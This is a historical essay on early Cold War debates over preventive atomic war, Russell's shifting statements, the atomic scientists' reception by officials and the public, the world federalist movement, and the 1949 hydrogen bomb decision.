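Russell was badly wrong about those consequences. Lackey points out that a short, decisive war required many bombs and a reliable way to deliver them. The United States had thirteen atomic bombs in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. Nearly half of its strategic bombers failed to take off in a 1947 exercise, and none completed its mission as planned in a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948. Lackey concludes that an attack in 1948 would have killed huge numbers of Russians and brought the Soviet army into Western Europe. Russell could not have known how few bombs there were,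 but strategists had already warned him that the bomb would not save Western Europe, and he repeated their warning to Marseille. Six months later, when someone at Westminster School asked why he expected a quick victory, he said that people who knew had told him so.

### Denials and an admission

Russell went on denying the press reports for years. In his Nobel Prize lecture in 1950 he joked that anyone who advocated preventive war should have to spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks. When the *New Statesman* wrote that he had wanted to drop bombs on Moscow, he replied in a 1951 letter, admitting that at the time of the Baruch Plan he had thought threats might get the Russians to agree. In 1953 he told *The Nation* that the story of his supporting a preventive atomic war was "a Communist invention", and he referred readers to the 1951 letter.

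In 1954 Marseille asked to publish Russell's letter of May 1948, and Russell agreed without checking its contents. He then explained in print that he had thought the Russians might give way under threat, although he had written in the letter that they would not. In March 1959 John Freeman asked him on BBC television whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," Russell answered. He added that he had not advocated a nuclear war, only great pressure that might have ended in war, and that the Russians would probably have given way. Asked whether he would have used the bomb if they had not, he said, "I should," explaining that a threat was useless from someone not prepared to have his bluff called.

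A reader pointed out that this contradicted the 1953 denial. Russell replied that when he wrote the denial, he had "completely forgotten" ever wanting such threats. That is hard to believe, because the 1951 letter he cited contained the admission. His 1969 autobiography mentions only two statements, both from 1948, but he made far more, most of them public.

The biographers Ronald Clark and Ray Monk suspected a cover-up. Perkins thinks Russell had really forgotten the letter to Marseille, and that when it reappeared he confessed to the milder position to draw attention away from it. He was by then a leader of the peace movement and had a reputation to protect. Blitz thinks he was muddled and tired of the question, since in the age of the hydrogen bomb a threat of war seemed to him as wrong as war itself. Most of the errors made his record look better, which supports Perkins's view. But his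 first answer to Freeman made his record look worse, and a man carefully hiding something is unlikely to have given that answer on television.

### What changed his mind

The ultimatum made sense to Russell only while one side had the bomb. On 3 September 1949, five days after the first Soviet test and before the West knew of it, he published an article urging the West to insist on international control "even to the point of war, if necessary". The news of the test removed the prospect of a short war, and in Perkins's account Russell then gave up the ultimatum. For a time he supported building hydrogen bombs to deter the Soviet Union, before he came to oppose nuclear weapons.

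In *Safety and survival*, a letter to *The Spectator*, the former British intelligence scientist Jones (1996) attributes the change in Russell's position to the Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953. The bomb was certainly a large part of the reason. By August 1954 Russell was writing that the human race could not survive if it went on organising wars, and that October he said people who still advocated war were living in "a fool's paradise".

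His opinion of the two governments was also changing. Blitz notes that the Soviet Union had backed down over Berlin in 1949 and that the Korean War had not spread to Europe. In his autobiography, Russell gave as reasons Stalin's death in 1953, the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in 1954, and Senator Joseph McCarthy's anti-communist campaign, which he saw as an attack on civil liberties. By 1955 he was working with Einstein on a manifesto against nuclear war. But he never decided that his earlier advice had been wrong for its time. He wrote in the autobiography that if the West had made the threat in 1948, it might have avoided the evils of the Cold War.

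## Who else argued for preventive war, and how close did it come to policy?

Russell threatened the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Other people proposed an attack more plainly. Zaidi and Dafoe write that many in the United States and Britain favoured force during the atomic monopoly, and they name generals, journalists and a campaigner for world federation. Other writers add scientists, including Szilard and Urey, who were leaders of the atomic scientists' movement. The evidence varies a great deal from person to person, and it is poor for both Szilard and Urey.

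### Von Neumann and Williams

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician, worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, advised the Air Force after the war and joined the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954. He was not prominent in the scientists' organisations. In *Passing of a Great Mind*, a *Life* article published weeks after his death, Blair (1957) called him one of the few scientists to advocate preventive war and reported that he was saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

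Blair did not say who had heard this or where, and von Neumann was no longer alive to confirm it. The article quotes two similar remarks, one about the Russians and one about the hydrogen bomb, and both replace "whether" with "when". Perhaps von Neumann talked like that, or perhaps Blair's informants polished his remarks. The opinion is better supported than the wording, since Blair had spoken to von Neumann's wife and colleagues and also gave von Neumann's reasons.

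Von Neumann thought the world had become too small for nations to run their affairs independently, so a world government was bound to come, and the sooner the better. He also thought nobody could set one up while Soviet Communism ruled half the globe. Einstein and Szilard had reasoned the same way up to this point, but they hoped Soviet leaders would change their minds, while von Neumann wanted to remove the obstacle. Later writers often connect his view with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent chooses, which he helped to found. Blair's article describes the theory but does not use it to explain von Neumann's opinion of war.

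In Blair's account, von Neumann first urged the United States to use its atomic weapons before the Soviet Union had any. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb by 1950, so if Blair is right that von Neumann made his famous remark that year, the remark was about attacking a country that might be able to hit back.

John Williams, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, is often listed with von Neumann as an advocate of preventive war. One source is a sentence by Jules Lobel, a law professor at Pittsburgh, who does not quote Williams and relies on the historian Marc Trachtenberg's *History and Strategy*. Williams may well have held the view, but Lobel also includes Szilard, which seems to be a mistake.

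### Szilard's letter to Bush

Gene Dannen, who has studied Szilard for decades, objected when an online article repeated Lobel's claim that Szilard had supported preventive war. He checked the references in Trachtenberg's book and concluded that Trachtenberg had misunderstood them. The article's author also looked into it, found some people's recollections and one document, and preferred to drop Szilard from the article.

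In January 1944, Szilard wrote to Vannevar Bush that he expected the bomb to become so powerful that there could be no peace if two powers had it, unless an "indissoluble political union" bound them together. It would therefore be essential to control all deposits of the bomb's raw material, "if necessary by force". He thought governments would hardly take such a step unless someone had used efficient atomic bombs in the current war and the public had grasped what they could do.

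Szilard did contemplate force here, presumably against any country that refused to let others control its uranium. That could have included the Soviet Union, but he did not mention it, and it was then an ally. He also did not write that the force should be atomic. The bombs he wanted used "in this war" were for use against the enemies of 1944. The US Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project treats the letter as a plea to speed up the work, so that the public would understand the weapon and accept the sacrifices peace would require. That reading fits his notes for a meeting with Bush six weeks later, Szilard (1944), *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, in which he complained at length that secrecy between laboratories and bad decisions by administrators had delayed the project by months.

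At most, the letter shows that a year and a half before Hiroshima, Szilard privately held a position close to the one Russell took publicly in 1945. After the war Szilard campaigned for agreement with Moscow. In 1947 he published an open letter to Stalin suggesting that Stalin speak directly to the American people, which is hard to reconcile with support for preventive war.

### What Urey said

In June 1946 Urey took part in a radio discussion with the sociologist Edward Shils and the lawyer Thomas Finletter, which the University of Chicago published as *The United Nations and the Bomb* (Finletter, Shils and Urey, 1946). Urey saw three ways to deal with the bomb: do nothing, which he thought the most likely; attack at once, while other countries had no bombs; or set up international control good enough to prevent the use of atomic weapons in war. He spent the rest of the programme on the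 dangers of the first and the merits of the third. He said that if the country did nothing, Americans would lose their liberties and atomic war would come anyway.

Nobody in the studio defended the second option. Finletter thought a self-governing people would never accept starting an aggressive war, though he conceded that Americans under an authoritarian government might do anything, including "preventive" war. Shils worried that the strain might become so great that people would want a war just to get it over with.

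Two months later Urey published an article in the first issue of *Air Affairs*, and newspapers quoted it widely. *An open letter to Dr. Urey, August 29, 1946* (1946) accused him of declaring that the United States might have to fight a war of world conquest to stop other nations from developing atomic weapons. The letter contrasted this with Einstein's appeal for a new type of thinking, which Urey had endorsed. The accusation is a hostile paraphrase. In London, The Spectator's *The Dominating Atom* (1946) quoted a milder statement, that the only alternative to international control was "to begin preparations immediately for the third world war", which does not necessarily mean starting that war.

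Urey was trying to frighten people into accepting control, as he had openly said he would, which meant describing the alternative as vividly as possible. Readers could easily mistake the description for advice, especially if they thought control was hopeless. In December 1949, after the Soviet test, Urey was still asking for a world government. According to *World Government Only Alternative to Future Wars*, a newspaper report from Washington, he wanted the Atlantic Pact countries to start with a limited political union among themselves.

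Of the scientists whom writers link with preventive war, only von Neumann both worked on the bomb and is directly reported to have wanted such a war. Most advocates of preventive war were not scientists.

### Writers and internationalists

The writers' proposals differed. James Burnham, a political theorist and former follower of Trotsky, argued in *The Struggle for the World* (1947) for bringing down the Soviet state by political subversion, with air strikes on military targets if that failed. George Fielding Eliot, a leading military commentator, proposed in *If Russia Strikes* (1949) that Washington demand that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its atomic plants. This was close to Russell's proposal, with a shorter list of targets. The brothers Joseph and Stewart Alsop called for preventive war in their *New York Herald Tribune* column. In all these cases Zaidi and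 Dafoe rely on Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990), a history of the preventive war question up to 1955.

Zaidi and Dafoe also name Ely Culbertson, an internationalist whom most Americans knew as an expert on the card game bridge. He had designed a world federation with its own armed force. They do not quote him, so it is unclear from their account whether he wanted a war, the threat of one, or an international force that might one day have to fight. But some internationalists did come to favour force, probably because they believed that only a world authority could prevent atomic war, and so saw the one government blocking it as an enemy of peace.

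### The officers

Zaidi and Dafoe list three airmen, again without quotations. Henry "Hap" Arnold commanded the American air forces in the Second World War, Carl Spaatz succeeded him, and Curtis LeMay took over the atomic bombers in 1948. They also quote James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, who wrote in 1947 that the years before any other power could attack with such weapons were "our years of opportunity". Forrestal was arguing for spending money on rebuilding Europe first, not for war. He thought the United States could accept the military risk while it had the atomic monopoly.

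*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes less famous officers at more length. Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie, in a classified memorandum to a Navy board, strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with atomic bombs. He also hinted at a surprise attack with bacteria if there was evidence that the Soviet Union planned one. Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wrote in an Air Force journal in 1948 that if the public were "enlightened" about the dangers, the government would have the power to act first.

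Major General Orvil Anderson, the main author of an official report on the bombing of Japan, made the most developed argument. He wrote in the report that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force meant for America's eventual destruction, so destroying that force before the enemy uses it is defence. The argument's weakness is that someone has to judge what the force is meant for. Soviet leaders could have made the same argument about American bombers, and Gentile finds that many American officers did expect the Soviet Union to strike first for this kind of reason.

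### A proposal that reached the President

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had a board evaluate the results of the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. Its chairman was the physicist Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and brother of Arthur Compton, and Ofstie was a member. In its final report of December 1947, the board warned that atomic, chemical and biological weapons together could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface". It wanted the country to revise its traditional idea of aggression, because "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense".

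The chiefs bracketed these paragraphs when they sent the report to Truman. They told him that so large a change was a political decision for him to make, but they did not argue against it. Forrestal explained in his own covering letter that the passages called for a law redefining aggression and "incipient attack". Under that law, the President would have a duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Retaliation normally comes after an attack, and Gentile thinks Forrestal chose the word to avoid fully endorsing the idea.

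Gentile calls all this preventive war, but that depends on what the proposed law meant by an "incipient attack". If it meant bombers loading for take-off, the President would have had authority only for a pre-emptive strike, whereas a definition that included a factory due to produce bombs in two years' time would have let him start a preventive war. The proposal never became policy.

### The war plans and the stockpile

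The planners who were working out how to fight the Soviet Union wanted to use atomic bombs early and in large numbers.

| Plan or study | Date | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Pincher | April to June 1946 | Bombers attack from Britain, Egypt and India, the Navy blockades the Soviet Union, and the country mobilises for a possible invasion |
| Broiler | November 1947 | A similar air offensive with much smaller forces; the planners count civilian suffering as a bonus |
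| Crankshaft | 1948 | Attacks on command centres, refineries, submarine docks and factories; the planners consider bombing the population to break its will, then draw back |
| Harmon Report | 1949 | A study of atomic attacks on seventy cities, which would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the people behind their government |

Gentile uses these plans to argue that American strategy before 1950 aimed at winning a war, and that the idea of deterring one came later. He is probably right about that. He also thinks that the emphasis on a fast, heavy first blow fit easily with preventive war. This is harder to accept, because the plans covered how to fight a war but left open who would start it, and staff officers prepare for wars that nobody intends to start.

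The arsenal was far smaller than the plans required. Even the 50 bombs of 1948 were too few to hit each of the Harmon Report's seventy cities once. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the planners had great difficulty choosing targets because they knew so little about where things were in the Soviet Union. The Harmon Report concluded that even if every bomb reached its target, the Soviet government would still be able to fight, and the bombing might help it rally the country.

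### Matthews and Anderson, 1950

Public talk of preventive war grew mainly after the Soviet Union tested its bomb. In February 1950 *Newsweek* reported that some members of Congress were beginning to discuss the subject, which had been almost forbidden. The Korean War started in June. On 25 August the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech, but Matthews kept his post until the following year.

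By then Anderson was running the Air War College, where he had taught for three years that attack was the only defence. Days after Matthews's speech, he told an interviewer the same. Time's *Background For War* (1950) quoted him as saying that, given the order, "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, removed him from the college. Vandenberg's civilian superior, Air Force Secretary Thomas Finletter, had thought in 1946 that a self-governing people would never accept a preventive war. Bernard Brodie, the early theorist of deterrence, wrote to Anderson that the incident had put his view before the nation more forcefully than anything else could have.

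*Time* took the idea seriously enough to set out both sides. It argued in favour that the American lead would never be greater, because a few hundred Soviet bombs could wreck American industry however many the United States had. It argued against that Anderson could perhaps destroy the factories but could not hope to find the bombs already made and hidden. *Time* guessed that there were more than 10 and fewer than 60 of these, though later estimates put the number at about five. The Soviet army would meanwhile take Western Europe, which *Time* considered worth more to the Russians than every target American bombers could destroy. It concluded that the United States would have a better chance in 1953 than in 1950, despite a smaller atomic lead, if sixty good divisions were defending Europe by then.

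### Why the government refused

*The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998), a paper on the use of the Munich analogy, recounts that when Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, he also told the Secretaries of State and Defense to re-examine the country's aims. The result, finished in April, was the secret policy paper NSC-68, famous for its alarm about the Soviet Union and its call for a huge military build-up. Its drafters considered preventive war but rejected it. They expected that an atomic attack would do great damage without making the Soviet government give in, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that it would be hard to build a decent peace after one. They did want American forces ready to make a pre-emptive strike if a Soviet attack was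 clearly on its way.

Truman wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Gentile reasonably warns against reading the late 1940s through such later statements, because Truman was defending his record. But Truman received a formal proposal at the end of 1947 and did nothing with it.

Zaidi and Dafoe give several more reasons why no attack came. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home. Many officials thought alliances and economic aid could contain Soviet expansion, and the military generally believed that Moscow wanted to avoid a fight. A limited strike on atomic plants would probably have led to a general war. Their crude estimate is that such a war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens, hundreds of thousands or even millions of people in allied countries, and tens of thousands of American soldiers.

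Officials' confidence in a long nuclear monopoly also helped keep the peace. Many were so sure of it that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1956, as the Pincher planners mostly did, had no reason to hurry into a terrible war. If the government had believed the scientists' warnings that the monopoly would be short, advocates of an early attack would have had a better case. Zaidi and Dafoe think a preventive strike could have become a realistic option if officials had been more alarmed about the Soviet project and had known where its plants were.

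According to H-Diplo, an online forum for diplomatic historians, Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars suppose. His evidence comes largely from the years after 1949, when officials feared that the American lead was a "wasting asset". After the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test in August 1953, President Eisenhower briefly considered a preventive strike. (Zaidi and Dafoe name the president as Truman, but Eisenhower had taken office that January.) He decided against it, and a policy paper he approved in January 1955 rejected preventive war outright.

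## How did officials, the press and the public receive the scientists?

The American government decided against preventive war, but it did not adopt the scientists' alternatives either. Officials needed the scientists to explain the bomb, and they let Oppenheimer draft most of the plan for international control. But many officials thought the scientists childish about politics, and security officials suspected some of them of disloyalty. The public admired the scientists, but poll results on their ideas varied greatly with the question asked.

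### Officials

Truman first met Oppenheimer in the Oval Office on 25 October 1945. Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023) compares the surviving accounts of the meeting. Truman asked when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Oppenheimer said he did not know, and Truman said, "Never." At some point Oppenheimer wrung his hands and said something about having blood on them.

The earliest account of Truman's meeting with Oppenheimer is Truman's own, from May 1946. Oppenheimer had written to him that the coming atomic tests at Bikini were unnecessary, since an atomic bomb would obviously sink any ship it struck. He also questioned the wisdom of testing weapons while the country was proposing to eliminate them. Truman forwarded the letter to Acheson and called Oppenheimer a "cry baby" scientist. That December he told the new Atomic Energy Commission that he had replied to Oppenheimer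 that "the blood was on my hands". The best-known version, in which Truman calls Oppenheimer a damn fool and wants him kept out of the office, comes from a 1969 interview with Acheson. Acheson claimed to have been at the meeting, but Truman's calendar lists only Oppenheimer and Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War. A biographer who had interviewed Oppenheimer reported a much kinder reply from Truman: "It'll all come out in the wash."

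There is therefore good evidence of Truman's contempt for Oppenheimer, but not of what he said to his face. Krepon, in *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, thinks Oppenheimer's remark about blood bothered Truman because he was already troubled by the civilian deaths in Japan.

Diplomats were just as dismissive. Kennan met members of the movement in the summer of 1946 and told the State Department in a report that August that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens" (quoted in Zaidi and Dafoe). When Einstein campaigned for world government in 1947 and 1948, the department called him naive and joked that the man who had popularised the fourth dimension "could think in only two of them" on this subject. John Foster Dulles, later Secretary of State, called the world federalists "obstructionists in the guise of perfectionists", according to Baratta's *On Realism/Federalism*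 (2019).

Kennan had a point about Soviet politics, since many of the scientists expected frank explanation to move Stalin, and it almost certainly would not have. But the officials did worse than the scientists at predicting how long the American monopoly on the bomb would last. Truman's "Never" and Groves's twenty years were far off, while the scientists' estimate of a few years was right. Being right about the monopoly did not win the scientists much of a hearing on diplomacy.

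### The security services

Officials had suspected the scientists since before the Cold War. In 1944 Churchill said that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Such suspicion became public in February 1946, when news broke of the Soviet spy ring in Canada. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Groves may have been the confidential source for the stories, though the leak may have come from the FBI or the Justice Department. Groves later played down the importance of the spying.

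Truman refused for a time to back a civilian commission because of the scandal. Support for international control also fell, even among scientists, because of rumours that the House Un-American Activities Committee, which hunted for communists, would investigate Oak Ridge. The movement's leaders had not expected any of this and found no effective answer. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine* describes a 33-page report on alleged communist infiltration of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, which an FBI agent completed in early March.

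The fear had some basis. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the Canadian project, had given the Soviet Union information and small samples of uranium, and in 1950 Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying. Neither man was a leader of the scientists' movement, but the movement had told the public that there was no secret to protect, and anxious listeners could easily take that as an excuse for giving secrets away.

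Most of the attacks on individuals came later. In March 1948 the House committee called Edward Condon, who had advised McMahon's Senate committee and now directed the National Bureau of Standards, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Early the same year the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard under the Logan Act for his open letter to Stalin. The act forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments that have a dispute with the United States. Szilard had published the letter in the *Bulletin* without sending it to Moscow, so prosecutors would have had to treat a magazine article as a negotiation. In 1950 the FBI began investigating Einstein and eventually collected more than 1,500 pages on him. The government never charged any of the three.

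The suspicion still changed how people behaved. In the spring of 1948 Louis Ridenour, the physicist who had warned about a bomb in a grand piano, wrote an angry letter to Lilienthal, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* reports his complaint that the commission avoided anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress". The scientists had fought for this civilian agency, and it was now afraid of seeming too close to them.

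### What the public took in

The press gave the scientists plenty of attention, and *Time* put Oppenheimer on its cover in November 1948. The best evidence of how readers responded is a survey that Eberhart (1947) reported in the *Bulletin*. Interviewers questioned people in June and August 1946, before and after the Bikini tests. 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb. Almost half had read about it in magazines, but fewer than one in a hundred had got most of their information from books. *One World or None* sold well for a book, but it cannot have been the main source for many people.

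The public accepted only the first part of the scientists' slogan of "no secret", "no defense" and "world control". Two percent thought other countries would never make a bomb, and five percent thought it would take ten years or simply "a long time". A quarter agreed there was no defence. Well over a third expected the United States to find one before anybody else had the bomb, reasoning that scientists who could invent the bomb could also invent a defence.

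A large majority of the public opposed giving the United Nations control of the bomb, and most of them understood this to mean handing the secret to foreign countries. A third of the public could not say, even in general terms, what the United Nations was for.

Half the people in the survey said they were not worried about the bomb at all, and only a quarter admitted they were worried. Most of the unworried did not deny the danger. They were too busy, or thought they could do nothing about it, or, as one put it, "I let the government worry about it." Some found the bomb's power reassuring, because they thought no government would dare start a war in which somebody might use it. This was roughly Brodie's case for deterrence, and the scientists' descriptions of destruction could lead people to it as easily as to support for world control. Eberhart doubted that repeating the same facts would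 make the public much more concerned.

### The polls

Zaidi and Dafoe cite several polls on the bomb, and Yoder's *The United World Federalists* cites two on world government. The table summarises the questions, with original wording in quotation marks.

| Date | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Should the United States share the secret with other countries? | About 70% against | Zaidi and Dafoe |
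| September 1945 | Can the United States keep the secret for long? | 90% no | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| October 1945 | Should the UN Security Council exercise international control? | 17% in favour | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| October 1945 | Should the great powers and others "agree that atomic bombs should never be used as a war weapon"? | 67% in favour | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| 1946 (Gallup) | Should the United States join in abolishing national armed forces and let an international police force keep the peace? | 52% for, 24% against, 22% undecided | Yoder |
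| October 1947 | Is Russia making atomic bombs in quantity? | About 60% yes | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| 1948 (Roper) | Should the United States act to turn the United Nations into a strong federation? | 63% in favour | Yoder |

The two results from September 1945 are logically compatible, because a person may want to keep a secret for as long as it lasts. But the scientists' case for negotiating quickly depended on people connecting the two points. Eberhart found that many did not. They would say that other countries would soon have the bomb and, a moment later, reason as if the American monopoly were permanent.

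More surprisingly, in 1946 half the country would have abolished all national armies, while most people would not let the United Nations have the bomb. The most likely explanation is that a question about armies in general did not make people think of Russia. Eberhart reported that distrust of Russia was very widespread and shaped opinions on the secret. Old Magazine Articles, summarising a 1947 article, reports that within a year of victory over Japan Gallup found almost nobody who thought Russia would cooperate, and that 65 per cent expected another war within 25 years.

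Politicians did respond to public opinion. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, domestic pressure pushed Truman to commit himself to international control before Byrnes had tried to get concessions from Moscow. Graham's thesis *The Politics of Failure* (1989), which draws on more than 500 surveys, concludes that a view with 60 to 69 per cent support usually influences policy even when powerful officials resist it, and that a view with 70 to 79 per cent has even more influence. By this standard, the majority against sharing the secret carried great weight. The 63 per cent for a federation should have carried some, but it had little visible effect. Perhaps people were expressing a hope and had not thought about what they would have to give up for it. Graham also found that the public knew roughly twice as much about nuclear weapons as about the negotiations to limit them, and cared roughly twice as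 much.

### The rise of the world federalists

By mid-1949, about eight organisations were campaigning for world government in the United States, according to *World Government* (Draper, 1949), an article in a socialist weekly. The largest was the United World Federalists, which five groups had founded in February 1947 at a meeting of 327 delegates in Asheville, North Carolina (Flax, 2022, *The U.S. Campaign for Democratic World Federation*). The delegates included Cousins and Finletter. The first president was Cord Meyer, a young Marine officer who had lost an eye in the Pacific war. Einstein was a famous supporter, but most of the organisers were not scientists.

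Yoder puts the founding groups' combined membership at about 18,000. By 1949 the organisation had 45,000 members in 720 local chapters. *JFK, One World or None* (Wofford and Daley, 2014) gives nearly 50,000. Harris Wofford had founded the Student Federalists, one of the groups that merged. *World Federalism in the Student Field* (Falk, 1949) reported that the student division claimed 9,000 members on 250 campuses.

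The federalists also did well with state legislatures, largely thanks to Robert Lee Humber, a North Carolina lawyer who had begun lobbying them during the war. By 1948 he had persuaded 16 to ask the federal government to support a world federation. Flax counts 23 in all, and Wofford and Daley write that more than half the states passed a resolution of this kind between 1941 and 1951. In a referendum in the autumn of 1948, Connecticut's voters supported the federalists by 130,548 to 11,467. But these votes committed nobody to anything, and a legislator could support a distant ideal without facing any consequences.

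The high point came in June 1949, when 8,000 people attended a rally at Madison Square Garden in support of a resolution in Congress. The resolution would have made it a fundamental aim of American foreign policy to support the United Nations and turn it into a federation open to all countries, with limited powers sufficient to prevent aggression by making and enforcing world law. Wofford and Daley count 91 sponsors in the House, including the future presidents John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, and 21 in the Senate. The resolution would not have had the force of law, and its text did not settle what to do if the Soviet Union refused to join. The Senate debated its own resolution in 1950 (Pointer 2019), but Congress adopted neither.

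### The fall

The opposition organised in 1950. Witnesses from the Veterans of Foreign Wars, the Society of the War of 1812 and other patriotic societies told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United World Federalists were subversive. Joseph Kamp, a pamphleteer, published the names of members of Congress who had supported the group. The Sons of the American Revolution (1951) listed the resolution's sponsors in their magazine.

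States then began to rescind their votes. In 1951 Maryland repealed the resolutions it had passed in 1943 and 1949 (Archives of Maryland, *Session Laws, 1951*). Its legislators objected to a plan to merge American sovereignty into a world government that could tax people directly, take over its members' debts and gold reserves, and regulate their currencies. They also accused the federalists of pretending to work through the United Nations. The United World Federalists had asked for much less, and their full name included the words "With Limited Powers Adequate To Prevent War". But other campaigners did want broader powers, and opponents could attribute the most ambitious plan to anyone who used the phrase "world government".

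Virginia's senate likewise objected to the surrender of sovereignty. In January 1953 a North Carolina state senator urged his colleagues to rescind their resolutions of 1941 and 1949, according to the State Library of North Carolina's *N&O Index Card*. Hartford Business Journal's *State House unanimously agrees* reports a much more recent vote in Connecticut to withdraw an old call for a constitutional convention on world federal government.

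Membership was still about 40,000 in 1951 but had fallen to 17,000 by 1956, when the organisation's yearly income was down from more than $180,000 to about $65,000.

### What cost them their standing?

Much of the campaigners' failure was due to events outside their control. Joseph Baratta's history, *The politics of world federation*, gives the coming of the Cold War by 1947 as the main reason. According to Inkstick, the Cold War and the Red Scare, the period's anti-communist panic, pushed the atomic scientists aside.

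The dates support this explanation only in part. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin that June, but the federalist movement kept growing into 1949. Stalin was by then very unlikely to join a federation, but many Americans apparently wanted one because the danger of war was growing. Falk noticed in June 1949 that growth among students had already slowed, but the steep losses came only after the Soviet atomic test, the start of Senator McCarthy's campaign and the outbreak of the Korean War.

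The Korean War probably did the most to change the federalists' demands. With American soldiers fighting communist armies under the United Nations flag, it became hard to campaign for a world government that would include the Soviet Union. In 1950 the United World Federalists' assembly reaffirmed that a federation must be open to every country, but in 1951 it endorsed a partial federation in case the Soviet Union would not or could not join. Meyer joined the CIA that year.

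Yoder blames the federalists' decline partly on this retreat. They had called nationalism the great threat to humanity, but then answered nationalist attacks by proving their own patriotism. They barred communists from membership. When an American Legion official challenged Cousins after a federalist play in Maryland, he replied, "My real flag is the U.S. flag". Cousins later said the organisation had been strongest "when its message was purest".

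It is unclear whether defiance would have worked better. When the Veterans of Foreign Wars complained that Truman had appointed Finletter, a federalist, as Secretary of the Air Force, Truman said the complaint gave him "a pain in the neck" and kept Finletter. Ordinary members had less protection. A broadcaster called a California schoolteacher a communist because of her work for the federalists, and she had to go to court, where she won more than $50,000 in 1953. A member with a job to lose might reasonably have left the organisation, whatever its message.

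The federalists' politics do little to explain the suspicion they faced. Both Republicans and Democrats sponsored their resolution, and Moscow radio called Meyer the "fig leaf of American imperialism". The atomic scientists were more vulnerable to suspicion because they tended to be progressive, had colleagues abroad and had handled secrets.

What the scientists asked for mattered more. They won civilian control of atomic energy within months of the spy scandal, but international control and world government both required Soviet consent, so the popularity of those two proposals rose and fell with the Soviet Union's reputation.

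The campaigners had also expected fear of the bomb to help them. The Soviet test of August 1949 should have been their best argument, since it confirmed their prediction that the American monopoly would be short. But the United World Federalists gained no members from it, and within five months Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. Baratta, who has himself worked for world federation, concludes that appeals to the fear of nuclear war will not succeed, because national leaders are much better placed to use that fear.

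## What did the atomic scientists achieve?

By the autumn of 1949 the atomic scientists had failed to win international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union had the bomb. Most of them now asked for less. They wanted the United States not to build the hydrogen bomb, or to promise not to use it first, and later they wanted governments to stop testing nuclear weapons. Governments eventually granted some of these requests, though it is often hard to show that the scientists were the reason.

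### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of light nuclei. Once its designers can ignite the fuel, they can make the explosion larger by adding more fuel, which is cheap. On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to make an all-out effort to build one. The commission asked its scientific advisers for an opinion.

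The General Advisory Committee (1949) met for two days under Oppenheimer, and none of the eight members present supported the effort to build a hydrogen bomb. They objected because a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs would be good for little except destroying cities. They gave a determined attempt a better than even chance of success within five years. The same report recommended studying new plants for nuclear material and doing more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they were not asking for disarmament.

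The members disagreed about whether the United States should renounce the hydrogen bomb regardless of what the Soviet Union did. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the weapon "should never be produced". If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they thought the American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate answer. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed that the President invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without exploding one, and instruments outside the country would probably detect the explosion, as they had just detected the Soviet atomic test.

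Nobody took up the Fermi-Rabi proposal, although it avoided the quarrel over foreign inspectors that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, examined the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He found no record that anyone had asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, and no evidence that Acheson, by then Secretary of State, ever studied their idea. Acheson did listen to Oppenheimer and Conant, but could not see why American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint. Bundy writes that neither scientist ever gave a solid reason for expecting it.

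The hydrogen bomb's supporters lobbied much harder than its opponents. Teller, Ernest Lawrence and the physicist Luis Alvarez lobbied the Pentagon, and Senator McMahon, whose bill the scientists had backed in 1946, sent Truman a 5,000-word brief. The advisory committee kept to its secrecy rules, and Rabi later regretted that it had left the lobbying to the other side. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three chief advisers on the question for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when they nodded, he said that "we have no choice".

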